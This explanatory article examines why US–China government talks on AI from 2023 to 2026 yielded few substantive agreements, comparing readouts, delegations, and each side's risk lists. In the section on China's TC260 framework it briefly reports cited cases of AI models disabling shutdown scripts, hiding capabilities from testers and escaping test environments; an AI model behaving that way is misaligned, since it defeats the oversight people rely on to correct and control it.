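# Why US–China talks on AI have produced so few substantive agreements

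## What have US–China talks on AI produced so far?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have held occasional official talks about its risks since November 2023. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a think-tank study of the talks, identifies the misuse of these models for cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most likely starting point. In its most optimistic scenario, the two governments would also discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

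By early December 2026, three years of contact had produced several statements by the countries' leaders, a dialogue that each government calls by a different name, and a promise to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Neither government had published a commitment that limits what it may build or deploy.

After a summit, each government usually publishes its own summary, known as a readout, and the two often differ, which makes it hard to tell what was agreed. A point that appears in only one readout is weak evidence of an agreement. The talks described here are all Track 1, meaning they are between governments. Private experts from the two countries also meet (Track 2), but they cannot commit either government.

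### From Woodside to the pause

The talks began with an agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement in two sentences (*Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result, found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, and noted that nobody had made clear what form the talks would take.

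Officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, where both affirmed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Before the summits of autumn 2026, Asia Society considered this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

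The Geneva channel for official AI talks ended after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, though the two governments kept talking about other issues. At Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, each pledged to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation, chiefly export controls on chips and rare earths, as the China specialist Paul Triolo recalls in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The next agreement on AI came eighteen months after the Lima statement.

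The launch of an American AI model seems to have helped end the gap. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced the model, called Mythos, and warned that it could put computer security at risk worldwide. Days before Trump left for Beijing in May, US officials cited Mythos when they told reporters they would explore a new channel for regular talks on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*. Lizzi Lee argues in the DigiChina collection that Chinese officials first took Mythos for American hype or a pretext to restrict access. She says they came to worry that US firms would build powerful hacking tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed.

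### Three summits in 2026, and two accounts of each

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft, poultry imports and the denuclearisation of North Korea, but does not mention AI. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. When someone asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

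China formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. His statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or lead agency. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement, and Asia Society took this as an early sign that the American side was less institutionally ready than the Chinese.

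The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue but differed over whether to list it among the summit's written achievements. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that Guo was confirming something US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told the press. The White House addressed its fact sheet to American workers, farmers and industry, and may have left the dialogue out simply because a plan to discuss AI risk would not appeal to them. Still, in May only one government had confirmed the dialogue in writing.

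The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for a round of trade talks. Despite its headline, the Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its closing line. China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which is true only of the period since the Geneva talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Bessent's disclosure that the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

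Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published written accounts of the outcome. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the Friday night. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day, with AI in seventh place. The two texts match on the main points, recording a new dialogue for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

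The American and Chinese documents use different names for the dialogue. The American document calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reports that both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", uses "AI" throughout and records no agreement about vocabulary. The difference is small, but it means that the two governments published different accounts, within a day of each other, of a point on which the US claimed full agreement.

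The two governments differed more in how they described the purpose of talking. On the morning of 24 September Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside Trump at the White House, spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep its development under human control. Two days after that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). In a post that Stan quotes, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that no such dialogue could be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

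On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the year's third summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met on 19 November, and the accounts released afterwards hardly overlap.

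The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, which gives only Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The readout does record that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it doesn't mention military AI, which was the main point of the American account. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The difference would matter a great deal in a written agreement,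 and it is hard to know which version, if either, Xi accepted.

Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected. The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November.

### How far up the ladder?

Governments can commit themselves to different degrees. The weakest form is a leaders' statement, which records a view both governments share and commits them to nothing further. A dialogue goes further by obliging officials to meet. A communication channel adds a standing line, staffed at both ends, for use between meetings and in an emergency. A political commitment is stronger still, because each government promises to do something or refrain from it, though no court could enforce the promise and a breach would harm only the government's reputation. The strongest form is a binding agreement, normally a treaty,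 and breaching it violates international law.

The table places each contact on that ladder.

| When and where | Result on AI | Who announced it, and in what form | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Agreement to set up government talks | Both governments, in separate summaries | Promise of a dialogue |
| May 2024, Geneva | First round of talks between officials | Both governments, in separate summaries | Dialogue |
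| 16 November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House readout; a Chinese summary echoed it | Leaders' statement |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | Pause in official AI talks | None | None |
| Mid-May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry, at a briefing; US officials only orally | Promise of a dialogue |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First exchange; US proposal on notifying incidents | One line from Xinhua; remarks by Bessent | Dialogue |
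| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Named dialogue; agreement to establish an incident channel | White House fact sheet; Chinese list of eight outcomes | Dialogue, and promise of a channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | China: Xi's call for human control of AI. US: agreement on humans in military decisions | Chinese readout; Bessent on television | Leaders' statement |
| Mid-December 2026, Miami | Meeting still to come | None | None |

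An agreement's place on the ladder is a poor guide to its content, though, because a treaty can be too vague to break and a political promise can be exact. It matters more whether the agreement is substantive, meaning precise enough about what each side must or must not do that someone could recognise a breach. A substantive agreement meets four tests. It specifies an act that each side will perform or avoid. It sets a threshold at which that duty begins, such as a model above a certain capability or an incident above a certain severity. It requires each government to name a body that answers for compliance. And it gives each side a way to check compliance without relying on the other's word.

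The two governments can meet most of these standards. In the same Beijing fact sheet that omits AI, China commits to buying at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, with the first year prorated. The fact sheet names no Chinese ministry as responsible, although it does create a joint Board of Trade. The promise meets the other standards because it specifies an action and an amount, and either side can check it against customs figures. Farm products such as soybeans are an easy case, since counting them reveals no secrets and their definition needs no negotiation.

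The AI results do much worse. The Lima statement comes closest to specifying conduct, since it reserves one decision for humans. But it leaves open how far a human may rely on a machine's advice, makes no agency responsible and provides no way to check compliance. The dialogue passes only in a trivial sense, since the two sides need only meet, and it is easy to see whether they did. The incident channel looks more promising because it would require someone to act. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government could stay silent about a serious incident without violating either September text.

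The Shenzhen outcome, as Bessent describes it, would be the most substantive so far if it were in writing, because "No major military operation without a human involved" is a rule about conduct. It would still need a definition of "major", a responsible agency on each side, and some way for each military to learn how the other makes its decisions.

The talks resumed only in May, so it may be too early to expect much from them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Their view seems fair, since a channel with no rules can still carry a useful warning, and governments that later reached precise agreements have often begun with loose ones. The two governments may also have private understandings, but outsiders cannot hold them to unpublished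 promises. They have also now made a loose start twice, in 2023 and 2026, and the first attempt lapsed before it led anywhere.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi should meet for the fourth time in 2026. American planners have treated the summit as a backdrop for that meeting since at least July (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The known agenda is about trade, as the two presidents have yet to settle reciprocal tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods or the future of their tariff truce. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after their Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced an AI text for Miami, and the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all.

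## What happened in Geneva in 2024, and how did the delegations differ?

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, the only official session on AI before 2026, produced no agreement. Former American officials have since said this was because the United States brought technical experts and a list of dangers, while China brought diplomats who wanted to talk about chips. Their account has strongly influenced the American debate over whether to talk again, but the public evidence supports only part of it.

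### Seven hours in a hotel

Roughly nine officials from each side met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times. Two technology officials led the American team: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy) and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese team was led by an official with a regional portfolio, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the ministry's readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

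Before the talks, American officials kept public expectations low. One told reporters that the talks would cover "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would not aim for any particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Each side was to explain how it defined "risk" and "safety" and what it was doing about them at home, and then the two would compare views on international governance, as Han reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). The Americans ruled out discussing joint research in advance and said that their "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on AI chips, were "not up for negotiation".

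The US delegation did, however, plan to raise its own concerns about China's military and security uses of AI, according to an official cited in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

The next day each government published its own readout.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the meeting | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other issues of concern |
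| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | People-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
| How to reach international rules | Build a global consensus on that basis | Use the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

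The two governments described the agenda differently. The last item on the ministry's list was *gezi guanqie de qita wenti*, which means other issues that concern each side *respectively*. Export controls concerned China, so they were a legitimate topic under that description but a digression under the American one.

Both governments used a meeting about shared risks to object to the other's conduct. The White House did not explain what misuse of AI by China it meant, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Neither readout gives a date for a second round. Only the week before, climate negotiators from the same two countries had committed to further technical work, according to *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (Tech Diplomacy, 2024). So poor relations in May 2024 cannot fully explain why Geneva produced so little.

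### Did China send only diplomats?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on US–China AI at the National Security Council under Biden, gives the bluntest account of how the delegations differed. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent "leading technical experts who outlined areas of greatest shared risk", while China "sent diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account without citing a source, and concludes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

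The White House's own readout contradicts the literal claim about diplomats. It lists the same six Chinese bodies as the Chinese readout, and only two of them, the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, handle foreign affairs. The other four were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, algorithms and generative AI services. American officials had told the press they expected only the foreign ministry and the planning commission, according to a Washington Post preview preserved by Longterm Wiki.

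A looser version of the charge could still be true. Six bodies shared about nine seats, so most can have sent only one or two people, and a ministry can fill its seat with someone from its international liaison office who has never tested a model. Neither government named its officials below the delegation leaders. For the American side, the White House listed only itself, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and didn't mention the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce body that tested models. McGuire may well be right about the American experts, but outsiders can't identify the experts in either delegation.

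The claim about export controls has better support. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as "academic, almost theoretical" and quickly turned to the controls. China's foreign ministry confirmed at the time that its delegation had protested against them. Nobody has established how much of the seven hours the protest took up. The Japan Times reported the same month that officials on both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. That specific danger became the subject of the Lima statement six months later.

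The timing of the American recollections also matters. They date from the spring of 2026, when Washington was debating whether to resume talks, and McGuire used his to argue for tighter export controls. The Los Angeles Times sources remembered "high hopes" that the Chinese abruptly dashed, but officials in 2024 had told reporters to expect very little. Both could be true, since governments often play down hopes they hold in private, but the recollections do not establish how participants saw the meeting at the time.

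Two of Biden's officials also disagreed about China's attitude. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders regarded loss of control over AI as abstract and not very relevant to how China was using it. He thought Xi and his foreign minister sincerely wanted a channel but felt much less urgency than the Americans. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was either uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its risks. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger should make China more willing to talk about it. Evidence alone would change less if Remler is right, because the indifference would then have been at least partly a bargaining position.

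The Chinese account is less detailed and just as partisan. China's delegation presented its principles, supported a leading role for the United Nations, and stated what CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) calls its "solemn position" on American restrictions. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, defended the protest in the state-run Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). He argued that China raised the restrictions because it wanted a stable relationship in which everyone could benefit from AI, and that the United States was using AI as a weapon to hold China back. Neither Li nor the other scholar quoted in the report claims to have attended the meeting.

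In 2024, export controls were the American AI policy that affected China most, and US officials had ruled out discussing them before the meeting began. For that reason, a Chinese official could reasonably have doubted that a meeting about the dangers of AI was complete without them. It would have been just as reasonable for an American official to reply that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten both countries regardless of chip sales.

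The talks were closed, and no transcript is public. Outsiders do not know which risks the Americans presented, whether they brought test results, whether anyone from the Chinese technical ministries answered them, or what the officials reported to their capitals. The named participants and former officials who have described the talks in detail are American.

### Two ways to run a negotiation

The delegations might have struggled even if both had been full of engineers, because they seem to have disagreed about how a negotiation should proceed.

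One disagreement was over where to begin. The American method starts with a particular danger, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Experts from both sides establish whether the danger is real, then compare ways of testing for it, and only then ask what their governments might promise. General principles come last, if at all. In the method seen in China's readout, the two sides first agree on what AI is for and who should govern it, and officials then work out rules that fit. Starting with a particular danger lets rivals cooperate on one problem without settling the rest of their relationship, but a country could accept a series of technical limits before it knows whether they add up to a permanent disadvantage. Agreeing on principles first protects against that. If AI must be "fair", for instance, a country that cannot buy the best chips has grounds to object.

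Richard Solomon, who worked on China at the National Security Council in the 1970s, described this pattern long before anyone negotiated about AI. In *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999), a study of talks with the United States from the opening of relations into the 1980s, he found that Chinese officials pressed for agreement on broad principles at the start and later used those principles against their counterparts. *American Negotiating Behavior* (2010), a companion book he wrote with Nigel Quinney, describes American negotiators as a mixture of dealmaker, lawyer, bully and preacher. The lawyer's wish for precise terms is easy to see in the plan for Geneva. The preacher may be there too, since one of the American officials who briefed reporters spoke of a competition "to shape the rules of the road".

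This scholarship is useful but can slide into stereotype. Solomon relied heavily on American records and participants, a weakness shared by accounts of Geneva. Readers may also attribute to culture what a country's position explains just as well. Any government that trails in a technology has reason to ask about principles first when the leader proposes detailed limits. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap". McGuire traces the suspicion to Chinese military strategists who believe that Soviet concessions in arms control talks helped to bring down the Soviet Union. Chinese officials could revise that lesson from history if they saw an agreement work in their favour.

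China also negotiates in detail when it wants to. For example, it has promised to buy specific dollar amounts of American farm products. In July 2026 it even took what is supposedly the American position. According to Quartz (2026), China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks, and planned to spend a month deciding which ministries should send officials.

The delegations also differed over *linkage*, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. The Americans wanted to discuss AI safety separately from other issues, while the Chinese treated it as part of the wider relationship. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher, argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that governments cannot fully separate a dialogue on AI from the general state of their relations. He expected export controls to affect any later round.

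Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes is less neutral than it looks. The American agenda excluded China's main complaint but left room for complaints about Chinese misuse and military AI. McGuire's proposal also links AI talks to other issues. He would keep export controls out of the dialogue but tighten them until China fell so far behind that it wanted an agreement. The controls would then give the United States leverage in the talks, even though it refused to negotiate over them. There are respectable reasons for refusing to trade access to chips for safety promises, but both countries have tried to use the rest of the relationship to get what they want on AI.

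The last difference concerned the delegations' authority to accept proposals. The American side treated Geneva as a working meeting at which specialists would learn what the other side feared and prepare later rounds. The Chinese readout ends with the presidents' "important consensus", which suggests that its delegation had come to carry out an instruction. An official with such a mandate can listen to a new proposal but can't accept it. The Lima statement fits this reading. Earlier in May 2024, an American official had publicly urged China to promise human control over nuclear weapons. China made no such promise in Geneva, but Xi made it in person that November.

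### What changed when the talks moved to the trade channel?

Economic officials lead the 2026 talks, with Bessent and Greer representing the United States and He Lifeng representing China. The choice of Bessent had little to do with technical knowledge; a senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he and Greer are "the point guys on China". The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* identified Bessent's Chinese contact before the Beijing summit as Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance. Liao had also worked on the trade talks of Trump's first term, according to Fortune (2025).

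This arrangement does remove one mismatch, since trade officials now face trade officials, and they have met often enough to know how the other side bargains. They are also more senior than the people who met in Geneva and closer to their presidents. Events in September suggest that this helps. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Chinese officials gave no public answer on 20 September to Bessent's proposal on notifying incidents. Within a week, both governments had announced the incident channel. Perhaps He had no authority to accept the proposal in New York, or perhaps both sides saved the news for the summit. Either way, a specific American proposal became a joint announcement in days, which never happened after Geneva.

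The new format does less to bring in technical expertise, since finance ministries and trade offices don't test AI models. Working-level teams stayed in New York for a second day, but their shared agenda covered trade and rare earths as well as AI. As of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The technical meeting that China reportedly wanted in July would have more research to draw on than the one in 2024. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. But specialists need their own meeting, with enough time and a mandate, and the trade format doesn't guarantee them one.

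Whether the talks are linked to export controls is harder to judge, because officials say the two are separate but have organised the talks in a way that suggests otherwise. Greer said that the New York talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Bessent had also said that chip controls did not come up when he met He in Paris before Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris*. By these accounts, the Americans have kept their 2024 rule of leaving export controls out of the talks.

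In practice the same few people handle both AI and trade. The New York meeting dealt with a formal AI dialogue and the new Board of Trade in one sitting, according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026). At the time, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November. On the day of the meeting, Bessent presented the AI dialogue in a speech that also covered tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment, The Straits Times reported. In May he had described talks on "AI protocols" as one of the Beijing summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

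No public evidence shows that either side has demanded a trade concession in return for one on AI safety, or the reverse, but the format makes such a demand easy. A negotiator who wants better terms on tariffs can slow down the AI talks without saying so, and a dispute over rare earths could lead to the cancellation of a meeting about cyberattacks because the same officials would handle both. The link to trade could also help the AI talks survive a difficult period, since a government might put up with a tedious dialogue to protect a trade deal it values. The Geneva channel had no such deal attached and did not survive such a period.

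## Do the two governments mean the same thing by AI safety?

The two governments' ideas of AI safety overlap only partly. Both worry about cyberattacks carried out with AI, and official bodies in both countries have worked on the use of AI in making weapons. But China's official idea of AI safety also includes political content, employment and American export controls, while the American idea has narrowed since 2025 to something close to cybersecurity. Translation hides some of these differences.

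### One word for safety and security

English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for protection against unintended harm, such as a model ignoring an instruction to stop, and "security" for protection against deliberate harm, such as a thief copying a model or a criminal using one to break into a bank. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), so a translator has to choose between the two English words.

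Official translators render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security", sometimes on the same title page. On the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current version of China's main list of AI risks, the word is translated as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the name of the committee that wrote it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), uses both in its full translated title, which begins with "Cybersecurity Technology". ChinAI's translation of a Chinese think-tank report gives both options in the title, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

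*Anquan* also covers the security of the state. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, wrote that the 2025 version of the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025). An American safety researcher would probably see these as three separate subjects, and might not count social stability as a safety matter.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". If the two governments promised to "cooperate on AI safety", the Chinese text would promise cooperation on *anquan*, and a Chinese official could fairly cite it when complaining about politically sensitive chatbot answers. Translation into Chinese can also lose the distinction between the two English words. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a change of priorities, but a literal Chinese translation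 would be the same for both names.

Negotiators can avoid much of this by naming the particular danger. Chinese has a separate word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), but its meaning is also unsettled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops working according to its rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer manage. An AI agent that deletes a database against instructions fits only the first sense if its operator can still switch it off. A duty to report every "loss of control" would therefore cover far more events under the first sense.

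English-language policy has the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an American proposal to replace state AI laws with a federal regime, points out that experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control. The proposal also attaches several legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. Even two English-speaking delegations would therefore have to agree on what these terms mean.

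### What each government puts on its list

TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years under the CAC's guidance. None is binding, but regulators may use the latest as a benchmark, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covered nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). TC260 sorted them into flaws in the technology itself, harms from its use, and wider effects on society, and set out five grades of severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The list included information content, open-source models that criminals could retrain, falling demand for labour, and emotional dependence on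 chatbots. TC260 also warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons knowledge, and recommended keeping sensitive material out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it recommended that humans keep the final decision and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

Version 3.0, from September 2026, adds the risks of AI agents and robots and has a more alarmed tone. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps make itself more capable, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

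The same version lists export controls as a risk. Under supply-chain *anquan*, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using them to cut off chips, software and services. By that definition, a Chinese official who brings up chip controls in a meeting on AI safety is still talking about AI safety.

The American government has moved in the other direction. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most important American text since then, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not contain the word "safety". In it, Trump ordered security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer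 may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence. It doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or jobs.

American officials worry about more than the order alone indicates. According to Asia Society, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

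| Risk | Chinese list | American list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Prominent in version 3.0, including attacks that agents start on their own | Centre of the June 2026 order | Overlap |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Version 2.0 warns of terrorists obtaining knowledge | Not in the order; agencies test for nuclear risk | Overlap, with different weight |
| Loss of control | A governing principle, with examples | Not in the order | Different weight |
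| Jobs, education, emotional dependence | In version 2.0 | Not in the order | Different weight |
| Theft of AI models | Version 3.0 lists stolen model weights | The order aims to stop theft "by adversaries" | Same danger, but each may suspect the other |
| Politically sensitive content | Main driver of binding rules | Not in the order | Conflict |
| Export controls | A threat to the supply chain | A tool of national security | Conflict |

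The comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because TC260 can easily add a danger to a voluntary catalogue, whereas Trump's order gives agencies work and deadlines. China's binding rules are a better guide to what its government will enforce, and Sheehan and Singer find that the main purpose of those rules has been to control political content. They expect that to continue, though they also think China turns voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after it released version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

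### A comparison of 44 documents

The most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts predates both of these lists. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included laws, standards, government policies and company papers, but left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

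Researchers fluent in both languages read every document line by line in the original. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk it described or the remedy it proposed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two authors then independently graded the agreement on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. They discussed any differences in their grades until they reached a consensus.

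They found strong agreement on the risks of unreliable systems and of users lacking information about how a system works. Documents from both countries also favoured consulting companies, experts and the public, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons. Privacy was the only risk on which agreement was weak.

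The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities obscures the finding most useful to negotiators, which is that both countries wanted to test models but tested for different things. A Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, put hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. Its test measured whether a model would produce forbidden text. Under Biden, the American approach was to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find online. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing obvious questions and still fail the American one. If the two governments agreed to "test models for chemical risks", both could comply while measuring different things.

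There are good reasons not to rely too much on the grades. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure whether different readers would label the passages the same way. Most of the American passages (161 of 189) came from executive branch documents, and many of those came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable. Both governments want reliability, for example, but neither needs the other's help to achieve it.

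Since 2024 each government has moved towards the other's earlier position. When the researchers collected their documents, loss of control was a much more common subject in American texts than in Chinese ones, and TC260, a Chinese standards committee, had added chemical and biological weapons to a draft standard and then removed them. By late 2026 TC260 was writing about recursive self-improvement, while the main American order covered only hacking. Both governments' lists of risks have changed a great deal in two years and could change again, so there is less reason to expect the gap to last than if the two had simply drifted apart.

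### Is one country racing while the other spreads AI around?

Many analysts think the lists differ because the two countries have different ideas of what AI is for. In their view, Americans are racing to build general or superhuman AI, while China wants to spread useful AI through its economy.

Negotiators who expect AI to develop in different ways can find each other's proposals irrelevant. People who expect a sudden leap to superhuman AI fear that one system will escape control or that a rival will build one first, so they want rules for the few most capable models. Those who expect AI to spread more like electricity think most of the harm will come from millions of faulty or misused products, which makes technical standards, labels on AI-generated content and a reliable supply of chips the natural remedies.

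There is good evidence that Beijing gives AI development more weight than risk. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it does so in both words and practice, and the government's AI+ plan calls for using AI to upgrade the whole economy, society and government. Despite its warnings about risk, even version 3.0 calls innovation the first priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

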